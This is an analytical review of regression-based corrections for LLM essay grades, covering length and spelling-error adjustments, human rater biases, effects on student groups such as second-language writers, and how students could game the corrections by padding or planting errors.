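Marking the errors did not help, and the small improvement came from the argument labels. This is weak evidence against error corrections, because the error finder marked only 4,397 errors in the 10,402 test essays. Ormerod noted that this was fewer than expected and had no human markings to check them against. LanguageTool flagged at least one error in every top-scored essay that Mathew and colleagues checked, although those essays came from other collections. It would make little sense to fit a coefficient to one tool's error counts and apply it to the other's.

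The scoring model was also trained on thousands of human scores, from which it could learn how raters treat errors. The misspellings were already in the plain text, so the labels may have added little information. An LLM grader without such training might benefit more from the labels.

Error counts look more useful for predicting separate language scores. Karjus and colleagues compared LLM scores with regression predictions for 1,545 trial exam essays by Estonian students in grades 9 and 12. The regressions used features such as the number of automatic corrections per word. Their predictions were closer than the LLM scores to the human scores for punctuation, spelling and word forms, and formatting, especially in grade 12.

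The regressions had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from human scores, while the LLMs had no examples, and because they could predict decimals, while the LLMs had to give whole numbers. The Estonian rubric also tells raters to base the spelling score on the number of errors, so an error count should predict that score well. With a rubric like that, a school might do better to replace the LLM's spelling score than to correct it.

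Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring zero-shot essay scoring*, went further and scored essays without any LLM grade. Their method, EASY, uses length, vocabulary and grammar. It starts with

$$S_1 = \log(1+n_w)\,\log(1+n_v),$$

where $n_w$ is the number of words and $n_v$ is the number of different words. For grammar, a language model corrects each sentence, and the method calculates the share of words that didn't need changing. If this share is 90% or less, the sentence gets zero. The grammar score $S_2$ is the average over all sentences. One wrong word therefore costs a 20-word sentence 5% of its credit and a ten-word sentence all of it.

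The final value is

$$S_1\,\big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,S_2\big),$$

where a lower $\alpha$ gives grammar more weight. If $S_2$ is 0.5, the essay loses 5% of its value when $\alpha$ is 0.9 and 40% when $\alpha$ is 0.2.

On ELLIPSE, EASY reached a QWK of 0.454 for grammar and 0.439 for conventions, while Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.137 and 0.161 when it scored the same traits directly. Much of EASY's advantage could come from using the right part of the scale, so these results don't show that the formula judges grammar better than an LLM. In the experiments by Kucia and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored ELLIPSE essays more than a point too low on average. By the calculation above, an offset alone could bring the larger Llama 3.1 70B to a QWK of about 0.49 for grammar.

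In EASY, errors always lower the score, whereas Mathew and colleagues want to soften a penalty that the model has already applied. EASY can still show how much errors matter to human raters. For overall scores, the best $\alpha$ was 0.9 on ASAP++, a version of ASAP with added trait scores, and 0.4 on ELLIPSE. A value of 0.9 leaves grammar almost no influence. For ELLIPSE grammar scores, the best value was 0.2. Even for conventions, a trait that both datasets score, the best value was 0.5 on ASAP++ and 0.3 on ELLIPSE. A weight for errors fitted to one set of essays may therefore be wrong for another.

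Estimating the weight from a few essays is risky too. Choi and colleagues first chose $\alpha$ from general expectations, with suggestions from the chatbot Claude, and then tried choosing it with 20 human-scored essays. Using the essays raised QWK for overall scores on ASAP++ from 0.558 to 0.620, but lowered it for grammar on ELLIPSE from 0.454 to 0.401. EASY requires estimating only this one weight, while the rule above requires estimating three coefficients, not counting any cut-points.

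## Is the human preference for long essays a bias or a sound judgment?

The preference is probably part bias and part sound judgment, and no published experiment seems to show the proportion. Students who write more in half an hour have often developed their ideas further, so raters have good reason to score long essays higher. But raters may also reward length itself, and a length correction reproduces both habits. The evidence of bias is firmer for spelling. In experiments, trainee teachers gave essays with spelling errors lower scores even on traits unrelated to spelling.

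Rangel and Davalos suspect that raters' preference for long essays is partly a mistake. They write that models that weigh length less "may be closer to the construct the rubric describes", meaning the ability the test should measure. Kucia and colleagues also think that raters confuse length with quality. Both teams infer this from correlations, and neither changed an essay's length and asked raters to score it again.

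### Proxies and the qualities they stand for

Ellis Page, who created Project Essay Grade in the 1960s, coined the terms "trin" and "prox". His *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* uses "trin" for a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as apt word choice, and "prox" for something a computer can measure to approximate a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Essay length was a prox for fluency.

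Page's first trial used 272 essays by high-school students, each judged by at least four teachers. Essay length correlated with their judgments of overall quality at 0.32, and spelling errors at −0.21. Average word length correlated more strongly, at 0.51. Together, the 30 measured features, which Page called "proxes", reached a correlation of 0.71. Almost three decades later, Education Week (1995) quoted Page as saying that the proxes "do a good job".

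But Page had no separate measure of the trins, the intrinsic qualities of writing that his proxes were meant to approximate. In that first trial, he used the teachers' judgments instead. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020), in *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, quote him explaining that he settled for correlates because nobody really understood what goes into judging an essay. If the teachers had liked long essays for no good reason, length would have looked like an excellent prox, and the analysis could not have revealed the mistake. A length correction has the same weakness, because it uses word count as a proxy for the human score, which is itself a proxy for writing skill.

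### Why a long essay might deserve its score

Many rubrics include the development of ideas as a criterion, and developing an idea takes words. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani cite the rubric for an essay in the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions. Under that rubric, a top essay typically develops its position fully, with compelling reasons or persuasive examples.

Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, call this view the appropriate heuristic assumption and the opposing one the judgment bias assumption. They review a study of primary-school writing in which length correlated at 0.62 with ratings of overall quality and also with ratings of meaning and communication, but at only 0.09 with ratings of grammar and spelling. If length simply impressed raters, it would probably raise the language ratings too, although longer texts also leave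 more room for mistakes. The weak link between length and human scores on ELLIPSE, where most traits concern surface language, also fits the appropriate heuristic assumption.

On the other side, human scores follow length even when the rubric never mentions it. Fleckenstein and colleagues also cite two comparisons of experienced and novice raters, in which the experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely. Experience may teach raters that length is informative, or it may teach them to agree with one another by relying on something everyone can see at a glance. Perelman takes the second view in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, arguing that raters agree on short timed essays largely because of length.

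### Trained raters and trainee teachers

To test the two assumptions, Fleckenstein and colleagues first analysed 2,389 essays by students in their eleventh school year in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to write about whether a teacher's ability to relate to students matters more than subject knowledge. Two trained raters at ETS scored each essay from 0 to 5.

The researchers combined each student's English grade, reading and listening results, and confidence in writing English into one measure of proficiency. More proficient students wrote longer essays, but the correlation was only 0.36. Proficiency and background variables such as gender explained 38% of the variance in scores, and adding essay length raised this to 62%. Among students of equal proficiency, an essay one standard deviation longer (82 words) scored 0.41 standard deviations higher, or about 0.3 points.

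Fleckenstein and colleagues say that this could indicate bias. But students with equally good English can differ in how much they have to say and how well they argue it, and raters should reward that. None of the proficiency measures was a writing test. The 0.3 points is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the bias than as an estimate of it.

The second study used 45 essays on which both ETS raters had agreed. It included five essays for each combination of three scores and three lengths, so length and professional score were unrelated. Using the same rubric, 84 trainee teachers with no experience of rating such texts each scored nine essays. The table shows their average scores.

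| Professional score | Short essays (up to 261 words) | Medium | Long essays (319 words or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| All | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

Among essays with the same professional score, the trainees scored long ones lower than short ones, mostly when the essays were weak. Random error in the professional scores can't explain this. Long essays are usually better, so a long essay that professionals scored 2 is more likely than a short one to have had harsh raters, and new raters should on average score it higher than the short one.

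If the professionals give credit for length itself, a short essay that earned a 2 must be better in other ways than a long essay that earned a 2, and the trainees saw this correctly. If the professionals are unbiased, the trainees undervalued length. Fleckenstein and colleagues find it implausible that beginners would be less biased than experts, so they treat the professionals' use of length as at least partly sound. This argument is weakened by the comparisons of experienced and novice raters that they cite, which give no sign that expertise reduces reliance on length. The mix of essays was also unusual, since only 15 of the 1,308 available essays were long and weak, and only 22 were short and strong.

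LLM graders do not clearly behave like these trainees, whose scores fell with length. The median correlations that Rangel and Davalos report imply a correlation of about 0.06, practically zero, between length and model score among essays with the same human score.

### More time, weaker link

Length matters less to scores when students have more time to write, which suggests that raters don't simply like long texts. In the results Perelman compiled from several College Board reports, a study by Milo Beckman, and writing tests at MIT, length accounted for 40–60% of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. For untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, the figure was 1.7%. Length also had little to do with the marks on British undergraduate assignments that Corsi and colleagues analysed.

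Perelman concludes that the importance of length is almost entirely an artefact of short timed tests on subjects the students may never have thought about. This doesn't settle whether raters are biased on such tests, because word count may be a fair sign of fluency when students have 25 minutes, and a poorer sign when everyone has had time to finish. The figures also come from different students, topics and raters. When an assignment sets a word limit, most essays are about equally long, so length can't explain much of the variance in grades even if raters still prefer longer work.

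*How long should a writing task be*, from the English-test company Duolingo, reports a more direct comparison. Writers given 20 minutes produced about twice as many words as writers given 5, but their scores were only slightly higher. Rangel and Davalos's published correction adds almost a full point when length doubles, before the cut-points turn the result into a grade. The tasks and scales differ, so the two results are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that length is a better sign of skill among writers who had the same time than when it comes from extra time. A length bonus fitted to 30-minute essays could therefore be badly wrong for homework.

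### Do people overlook spelling errors?

Mathew and colleagues suggested that human raters tolerate small errors in a well-developed essay, but the trainee teachers in one experiment were far from tolerant. Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, took two strong and two weak essays by school students learning English, all between 450 and 465 words long. They made two versions of each essay, one with a single spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and one with seven. Each of 51 trainee teachers scored four texts, two with few errors and two with many.

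The trainees gave the error-filled versions lower scores for spelling, as they should. But they also marked them down for paragraph organisation, support of arguments, grammar, vocabulary and task completion, although none of these had changed. Only the score for the introduction and conclusion did not fall. This halo effect averaged 0.63 standard deviations across the traits.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 66 other trainees. Before scoring, 30 of them read a warning that spelling errors strongly influence teachers' judgments of text quality, and the other 36 read only a request to be balanced and fair. The warning reduced the halo effect on support of arguments, vocabulary and task completion, but not significantly on the other three traits. The warning is only one sentence long, so a school could easily give it to teachers before they score a calibration set. Without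 it, a correction fitted to their content scores could build in a penalty for spelling.

Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues found similar effects without altering any texts (*Pursuing fair writing assessment*, 2026). They had 200 trainee teachers score stories by sixth-graders learning English on nine traits, and compared the scores with expert ratings. Trainees gave stories with better spelling higher scores on every other trait except coherence, even after the researchers accounted for the experts' ratings of all nine traits. The experts' spelling ratings predicted the trainees' grammar scores better than the experts' grammar ratings did. Part of this could be an artefact. If the experts' grammar ratings contain some error, their ratings of a related trait such as spelling will capture some of the differences in grammar that the grammar ratings miss. Jansen and colleagues' experiment doesn't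 have this problem, though it used only four essays.

None of this refutes the idea that raters overlook *small* errors, because Jansen and colleagues did not compare essays with a few errors to essays with none. A 450-word essay with seven errors per 100 words contains about 32 errors, while the cleaner versions had four or five. They also cite experiments from the 1960s in which texts with more than three spelling errors per 100 words got lower content scores than texts with three or fewer, which would fit some tolerance for occasional slips. The GRE rubric says that a top essay may have minor errors, so a model that deducts several points for them in such an essay departs from the rubric, while a rater who ignores them follows it.

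All participants in the 2021 and 2026 studies were trainee teachers, whereas the raters behind datasets such as ASAP were trained in scoring, which may have reduced the effect. Surface language also seems to affect the scores that models give. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen 2.5 72B consistently scored essays with informal or non-native phrasing below the human reference scores. Adjusting how heavily a model penalizes errors to match human scores may replace the model's halo effect with that of the human raters.

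### Three reasons why a word count improves the prediction

Length could improve predictions of human scores because raters reward length itself. In that case, correcting for length makes the grade agree better with raters but makes it a worse measure of writing.

Models could also fail to notice or credit development that raters rightly reward. Adjusting grades for word count would then restore some of the missing credit, but crudely, because a long essay that rambles gets the same bonus as an equally long one that develops an argument.

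The model's score could also be noisy. Any second indicator related to quality would then help, even if both raters and models treat length correctly, as the earlier calculation with a noisy copy of the human scores showed. The best remedy would be a more accurate model, and the length bonus should shrink as models improve.

The regression can't separate these explanations, because its coefficients depend only on the three correlations between human score, model score and length. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model measures writing skill perfectly, and that human raters give length a weight of 0.62 and skill a weight of 0.27, with the rest of their score unrelated to either. This would reproduce all three median correlations on ASAP 2.0. The noisy copy, whose raters have no bias, gives almost the same coefficients (0.62 and 0.29).

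Other results from Rangel and Davalos show that the models detect something besides length. Controlling for length lowered the median correlation between model and human scores from 0.53 to 0.36, but the correlation stayed positive for all 18 models.

The models also share judgments that the raters do not. If each model's score were the human score plus its own independent noise, two models would correlate with each other at only about 0.53 × 0.53 = 0.28, or about 0.38 after allowing for noise in the human scores. The median QWK between two models was 0.529, and the correlation can't be lower than that. The shared judgments could be mistakes, or good judgments that raters fail to make. Averaging more models won't remove them, which may be why combining models without a correction did not beat the best single one.

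### An experiment that could separate them

In *Wordiness*, Powers (2005) suggested study designs for testing whether length threatens the validity of essay scores. A direct test for LLM grading would start with real essays and make several versions of each. One would add words but no content, for example by restating points. Another would cut repetition but keep every idea. A third would add new reasons and evidence. Human raters and models would score all the versions, with no rater seeing two versions of the same essay.

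| If the main reason is that … | Human scores after padding | Model scores after padding | Human scores after real development | Model scores after real development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raters reward words | rise | do not rise | rise | rise |
| models miss development | do not rise | do not rise | rise | barely rise |
| model scores are noisy | do not rise | do not rise | rise | rise on average, but erratically |

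All three reasons may hold at once, in which case the experiment would show how much each contributes. But models compress the scale, so their scores will rise less than human scores after any improvement. The experiment would therefore have to compare the rise after added development with the rise after another change that raters value equally, such as better organisation. Padding also makes writing worse, so if human scores stayed the same after padding, a bonus for length might be offsetting a deserved penalty for wordiness. The trimmed versions would help to reveal this, since an unbiased rater should score them at least as high as the originals.

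Researchers have partly tested how models score padded text, though not with essays. When Walsh and Ivan repeated each short answer in full, the average length rose from 54 to 107 words and the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.82. Restating the scenario brought answers to 96 words and left the score almost unchanged at 3.12. Adding one stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the score slightly, to 3.28, but that sentence had some relevant content. In *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), an LLM judge scored companies' climate disclosures before and after they were doubled in length without new content, and most scores fell. So current models can score text without rewarding padding, at least on these tasks.

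Evidence about human raters is mostly missing. In *The Impact of Test Length on Raters' Mental Processes*, Nikmard and Tavassoli (2023) had three raters think aloud while scoring essays of about 200, 250 and 300 words by 12 learners of English. What the raters attended to did not differ significantly across the three lengths. But each length had its own topic, so the content changed along with the word count.

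A small test with human raters could still be useful. If the whole length effect among the ETS raters were bias, 82 words of padding should raise a score by about 0.3 points. With raters who agree as well as those did, 100 essays, each scored with and without the padding, would be enough to measure the change to within roughly 0.12 points.

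## Which students gain and which lose?

A length correction helps students whose essays are long for their quality and hurts students whose essays are short for their quality. It can therefore lower the grades of a group that tends to write briefly, even while average agreement with human scores rises. No published study seems to have compared student groups before and after a length or error correction. Rangel and Davalos break their results down by score, length and essay task, but not by student background. The nearest evidence comes from uncorrected LLM scores and from an older ETS program that also graded essays with a formula.

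### An invented class

A hypothetical class has 100 students, 80 in group A and 20 in group B. Both groups write equally well by the rubric, and the human raters score them fairly. At every level of quality, group B's essays are 40% shorter than group A's. The models give both groups the same scores, and the school then applies the coefficients and cut-points that Rangel and Davalos published. Each row of the table represents a fifth of each group.

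| Human score | Models' score | Group A: words | Group A: final grade | Group B: words | Group B: final grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 250 | 2 | 150 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 250 | 2 | 150 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 400 | 3 | 240 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 510 | 4 | 306 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 510 | 4 | 306 | 3 |

Before the correction, QWK is 0.67 in both groups. Afterwards it is 1.00 in group A, 0.62 in group B and 0.89 in the class as a whole. Every student in group B now gets one point less than the human score. A school that looked only at the overall figure would think the correction had worked very well.

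A 40% difference in length is large. If group B's essays were 10% shorter, each would lose about 0.15 from its score before the cut-points convert that score to a grade. The scores that earn a 3 span a range of 0.91, so roughly one in six of the essays in that range would drop to a 2.

Adding group B's essays to the calibration set would only reduce the problem, because the same length coefficient applies to both groups and most of the essays come from group A. A separate constant for each group would remove it, but two identical essays could then get different grades because of who wrote them, and a school may not be allowed to grade that way.

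The same reasoning works for real groups. Take essays that deserve the same score, and let $\Delta$ mean one group's average minus everyone else's. With both a length term and an error term, the correction shifts the group by

$$\Delta s = b_1\,\Delta m + b_2\,\Delta \ln w + b_3\,\Delta e,$$

where $m$, $w$ and $e$ are again the model's score, the word count and the errors per 100 words. The first term is whatever bias the model already has. In the published fit $b_1$ is 0.57, so the correction shrinks that bias while adding a new one for length. Some of the shrinkage disappears again in the final grades, because the cut-points are less than a point apart.

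### Informal and non-native phrasing

The March 2026 preprint *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* measured the bias that models start with by changing the style of answers while keeping their content. The researchers wrote 60 correct answers, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three more versions of each, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with non-native phrasing. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all 240 texts from 1 to 10.

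Style made almost no difference in mathematics and programming, but the essays lost points in every version. The table shows the average deduction, with the effect size (Cohen's d) in brackets.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 (4.25) | 1.20 (2.29) |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 (2.30) | 0.90 (2.92) |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 (1.19) | 0.30 (0.64) |

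The effect size of 4.25 is large mostly because the deduction varied little from essay to essay. Judging by the paper's p-values, d here is the average deduction divided by its standard deviation across essays. For Llama and informal language, that standard deviation was only about 0.45 points, so nearly every informal essay lost between one and three points.

The prompt told the models not to penalise grammar, spelling, style, informal language or non-standard English, but they still took points off. The researchers conclude that such instructions are not enough. However, they never ran the test without the instruction, so they can't rule out that it reduced the deductions considerably. The essays were also artificial. One informal mathematics answer contains "u gotta" and "boom", which is further from standard English than most students would go in an exam. Rewriting an argument in that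 style may also make it less clear.

Even so, the pattern is a problem for correcting grades by error count. Informality lowered an essay's grade three to four times as much as grammar errors did, but a grammar checker mainly counts grammar errors. A rule that gives points back for each error would therefore return the fewest points to students who were marked down most, for informal writing.

### Eleven first languages

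*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used real essays. Gayed fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on 480 human-scored essays, then used it to score all of TOEFL11, which has 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. The public version of TOEFL11 gives only a low, medium or high band for each essay, so Gayed sorted the model's scores into the same bands. The model's bands agreed with the published ones at a QWK of 0.702, just above the usual threshold.

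Within each band assigned by ETS raters, the model gave higher scores to writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish than to those whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The difference on the five-point scale was 0.33 points in the medium band, 0.30 in the high band and 0.21 in the low band. In the high band, the model agreed with the raters on 86% of essays by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. In the low band, it made more errors on essays by speakers of the European languages, moving about half of them up to medium, compared with only a third of those by speakers of the East Asian languages.

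The model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. The number of training essays from each group doesn't explain this gap, since 56 were by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers.

Gayed could not tell whether this is bias, because the bands are coarse. The high band covers scores from 4.0 to 5.0 and included 61% of German speakers, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers. The German speakers probably had more of the 5s.

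To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the human scores in each region follow a bell curve that matches the region's share of essays in each band, with a reliability of 0.8. An unbiased grader would then show gaps of about 0.11 points in the low band, 0.17 in the medium band and 0.27 in the high band. This would account for nearly all of the observed gap in the high band but only about half in the other two, and the rest may be bias. Gayed suggests that calibration could remove such a gap, but only after somebody has established that it isn't a real difference in quality.

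### Four kinds of writer

This section assumes that the error term gives points back for each mistake, as Mathew and colleagues intended. A fitted rule might instead deduct more points, which would reverse every effect of errors described here.

The corrections don't affect all second-language writers equally. A learner who writes slowly and makes many mistakes loses points for length and gets some back for errors. With the published length coefficient, an essay 20% shorter than others of the same quality loses 0.31. If it also has three more errors per 100 words, the two corrections cancel only if the rule returns about 0.10 for each error per 100 words. A more cautious learner who writes a few short, safe sentences loses just as much for length and gets nothing back.

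Other second-language writers would gain from both corrections. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) includes a study of ETS's graduate admissions test in which test takers in mainland China wrote longer essays than average, made more language errors and got lower human scores. Adding points for length and restoring points lost to language errors would both move their grades up, away from the human scores.

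Writers with dyslexia usually make more spelling errors, and they may also write less if spelling takes them extra effort. A shorter essay would lower their grade, while the correction for language errors would raise it. But that correction doesn't restore points the model took off for misspellings that the checker missed.

The closest evidence is fairly reassuring. In *Comparing Human and Automated Essay Scoring for Prospective Graduate Students*, Buzick, Oliveri and colleagues (2016) studied GRE essays by US students with and without learning disabilities or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The groups differed in essay length and spelling errors, but ETS's scoring program gave each group about the same average score as human raters did. However, dyslexia is only one of these conditions, and the program used many features besides length and spelling.

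*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) points out that students who speak a non-standard dialect may also write in it. A length term affects these students only if their essays are longer or shorter than others of the same quality. The error term is more worrying, because a checker may count a double negative as a mistake when it is regular grammar in African American English. A correction that adds points back for errors would then offset some of the model's penalty, while one that takes off more points would penalize the student twice.

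Research outside essay grading gives good reason to expect such a penalty. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models were more likely to continue African American English text in standard English, especially in response to its sentence structure. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which score chatbot answers during training, agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on African American English texts than on mainstream English ones.

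Concise writers lose most clearly. The formula lowers the grades of short essays, and if those essays are also accurate, it adds no points back for language errors. With the published coefficients, a 300-word essay that all three models score 5 ends up with a 4, and one they all score 6 ends up with a 5. An essay needs about 460 words to keep a unanimous 6. Rangel and Davalos recommend that people review essays with extreme predicted grades, but a strong short essay that the formula lowered to a 4 would not be among them.

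### ETS's experience with e-rater

E-rater, ETS's scoring program, has the same basic form as these corrections. It predicts human scores from a weighted sum of counted features, including measures of organisation, vocabulary and language errors. Before using it on the GRE, ETS tested it on more than 750,000 essays. On the "issue" task, which asks for an opinion on a general question, average human and e-rater scores differed overall by 0.01 standard deviations.

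The gap was much larger for some groups. E-rater scored issue essays from China up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did. On the "argument" task, which asks test takers to critique someone's reasoning, it scored African American test takers up to 0.18 standard deviations lower than human raters did. The next table gives average issue-task scores for essays from 2009 and 2010, taken from a later comparison in Wendler and Bridgeman.

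| Group | Essays | Human average | E-rater average |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 |

First language can't explain the result for China, since Taiwan shows no such gap. ETS researchers suspected that coaching schools in mainland China taught students to memorise long passages of correct but generic text. After expert raters rescored the essays with the largest disagreements, the researchers concluded that e-rater gave too much credit for length and penalised language errors too lightly. Adding points for length and restoring points deducted for language errors would make both mistakes.

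The experts also seemed to use conditional rules, while e-rater only adds up its features. For example, a rater might ignore length once an essay is off topic, which no single length coefficient can do. In a fuller report on this work, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) considered whether e-rater, the human raters or both were at fault.

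ETS dealt with the problem by using e-rater only to check human scores. If e-rater's score was within half a point of the human score, the human score stood. Otherwise, a second person scored the essay. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one human score. When it simulated this arrangement, it found no group differences of concern.

Whether a group's essays are scored too high or too low can also depend on the grader. The Hechinger Report describes ETS research in which ChatGPT was biased against Asian American writers, whereas e-rater had tended to inflate the scores of East Asian students on an English test. A group adjustment built for one grader could therefore worsen another grader's bias.

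### What a fair check compares

The obvious check is to take essays with the same human score and compare each group's average signed error before and after the correction. In the invented class, group B's average error would go from 0 to −1. GMAC, which runs the GMAT business-school admission test, used this kind of matching to examine its own automated scores. *Machines Imitating Humans*, from the American education research agency WestEd, describes a simpler version that compares each group's average human and machine scores and flags a gap of more than 0.10 standard deviations.

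Both versions depend on the human scores being fair. Suppose that raters take half a point off essays written in a dialect, with no basis in the rubric. If the model does the same, the signed error is zero and the check misses the bias. If the model is fair, the check makes it look half a point too lenient, and a correction fitted to the human scores could bring the raters' bias into the grades.

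GMAC defended the assumption by pointing out that its raters were extensively trained and knew about dialect differences. Training may help, but ETS (2013) lists stereotyping of groups among the known errors of human raters, and the trainee teachers described earlier let spelling affect their scores for argument. *Examining Rater Effects* describes a study of an American literature exam in which raters showed no gender bias as a group, but some consistently scored boys' essays unexpectedly high or low. This matters when one teacher scores a school's whole calibration set, because no one else's scores would offset that teacher's habits.

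Random error in the human scores causes a different problem, and it also inflated the gaps in Gayed's data. If the reliability of the human scores is $\rho$ and two groups have true averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, a perfectly fair grader will still show a gap between them at equal human score of

$$(1-\rho)(\mu_A - \mu_B).$$

If reliability is 0.745 and two groups' averages differ by half a point, the gap is 0.13 points. On ASAP 2.0 that is more than a tenth of a standard deviation, so a fair grader could fail the check. Comparing the gap before and after a correction is safer than judging either gap alone.

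Some evidence doesn't depend on the essay's human score. For example, ETS also checked how well e-rater's scores agreed with other GRE results and with undergraduate grades. A school could repeat the writing-style experiment by rewriting a few essays in another dialect or register and grading both versions.

Researchers could compare each group's grading errors before and after correction without collecting new essays. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, analysed demographic bias using PERSUADE, the collection that ASAP 2.0 extends, and Rangel and Davalos have released their code. Based on the agreement Rangel and Davalos report, about 200 essays per group should be enough to measure a group's average signed error after correction to within 0.1 points.

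## Can writers exploit the correction?

Writers can exploit a length correction because it gives credit for words whether or not they add anything, so a student who knows the rule can raise a grade by padding. Nobody seems to have tested this on a corrected LLM grade, but it follows from simple arithmetic, and people have been fooling length-sensitive scoring programs since at least 2001. A correction for language errors can similarly reward students for making mistakes.

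### What extra words are worth

In the regression that Rangel and Davalos published, doubling an essay's length adds 1.39 × ln 2 = 0.96 to the value that the cut-points turn into a grade. An extra point from all three models adds only 0.57. To make up for a point lost with the models, a student must therefore multiply the essay's length by

$$\exp(0.57/1.39) = 1.51,$$

which means writing 51% more words.

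A student can gain by padding an essay and risks almost nothing. An essay of 340 words, the sample's median, that all three models score 3 has a value of 2.90 and a final grade of 3. Padding it to 680 words raises the value to 3.87 and the grade to 4. The grade stays at 4 if one or two of the models take off a point for the padding, and returns to 3 if all three do. Even if all three gave the padded essay a 1, the lowest possible score, the value would be 2.73 and the grade would still be 3.

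Under the same rule, a student who cuts a 500-word draft to 332 words lowers their grade as much as if every model had scored the essay one point lower.

The students who wrote the ASAP 2.0 essays didn't know about the correction, so they couldn't have written to exploit it. The length of their essays depended on their ideas, typing speed and patience. The QWK of 0.758 therefore measures how well the correction works when nobody is trying to exploit it. Rangel and Davalos themselves warn that calibration with length "can reward verbosity".

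Once students pad, word count becomes a worse guide to quality. Suppose the logarithm of an essay's length is its natural value plus some padding, and that padding has nothing to do with how good the essay is. Among essays with the same model score, let $V_n$ be the variance of the natural part and $V_p$ the variance of the padding. The best length coefficient then falls to

$$1.39 \times \frac{V_n}{V_n + V_p}.$$

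If padding varies from student to student as much as natural length does, the right coefficient is about 0.70, and the old rule gives longer essays twice the credit they should get. If everyone pads by the same percentage, $V_p$ is zero and a new constant corrects the grades, so the extra words give nobody an advantage.

In a timed exam, padding an essay takes time that a student could use better, but at home a chatbot can double the essay's length in seconds. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that applicants already use chatbots widely. In *AI-assisted Writing*, Hao (2026) describes a related problem at ETS, whose e-rater program gave chatbot essays higher scores than human raters did. E-rater's developers had trained it on human writing, in which polished language usually goes with good reasoning, but chatbots can write polished prose without good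 reasoning. They can also make an essay longer with little effort from the student. Hao considers the problem most serious for unsupervised writing, which includes most homework.

### Getting paid for mistakes

Take the error correction from earlier, $s = b_0 + b_1\,m + r\,e$, where $r$ now stands for the refund for each error per 100 words. If one more error per 100 words lowers the model's score by $d$, it changes $s$ by $r - b_1 d$. Deliberate mistakes raise the grade whenever

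$$r > b_1 d.$$

If the refund is simply added to the model's score, $b_1$ is 1, so mistakes raise the corrected score when the refund exceeds the deduction. A fitted rule usually shrinks the model's score, which lowers this threshold. With $b_1$ at 0.57 and a deduction of 0.15, mistakes raise the corrected score if the refund is above 0.086.

One might hope that fitting the rule to human scores would prevent this. It doesn't, because essays with many errors tend to have other faults too. Let $D$ be how much the model's scores fall per error across the calibration essays, and $H$ how much the human scores fall. Least squares then sets the refund at $r = b_1 D - H$, and mistakes pay when

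$$b_1 (D - d) > H.$$

For example, suppose $b_1$ is 0.5, $D$ is 0.4 and $H$ is 0.05, so the refund is 0.15. If only 0.1 of $D$ comes from the errors themselves and the other 0.3 comes from weak arguments in the same essays, the student gains 0.10 for each added error per 100 words. Twelve deliberate misspellings in a 400-word essay, or three per 100 words, would add 0.3.

Some current models deduct almost nothing for misspellings. When Walsh and Ivan altered 5% of the characters in short answers, they damaged roughly one word in four or five, yet the average score fell by only 0.05, or about 0.002 points per error per 100 words. With 10% altered, the average was slightly higher than for the originals (3.21 against 3.11). If a school corrected such a model's scores for misspellings without measuring $d$, it would add back points that students had never lost.

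A safer refund uses the corrected copy described earlier. If the model gives that copy a score of $m_c$, the school returns a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference:

$$s = m + \lambda\,(m_c - m), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Adding mistakes lowers $m$ and leaves $m_c$ unchanged, so it can't raise the grade. This holds only if the corrector repairs every planted mistake and changes nothing else. If a chatbot also improved the style, the student would get credit they had not earned. At the list prices Rangel and Davalos collected, the second grading costs only $0.12 to $7.20 per 1,000 essays with open-weight models.

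### How people fooled the older scoring engines

ETS invited outsiders to try to trick its essay-scoring program, e-rater. According to NCTE, the American association of English teachers, they included writing specialists, linguists, testing experts and software experts. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) concluded in *Stumping E-Rater* that the program could misjudge essays if a testing company used it alone for important decisions. Participants found it easier to get undeservedly high scores than undeservedly low ones, and they could get high scores by repeating the same paragraphs. ETS later added flags for such essays.

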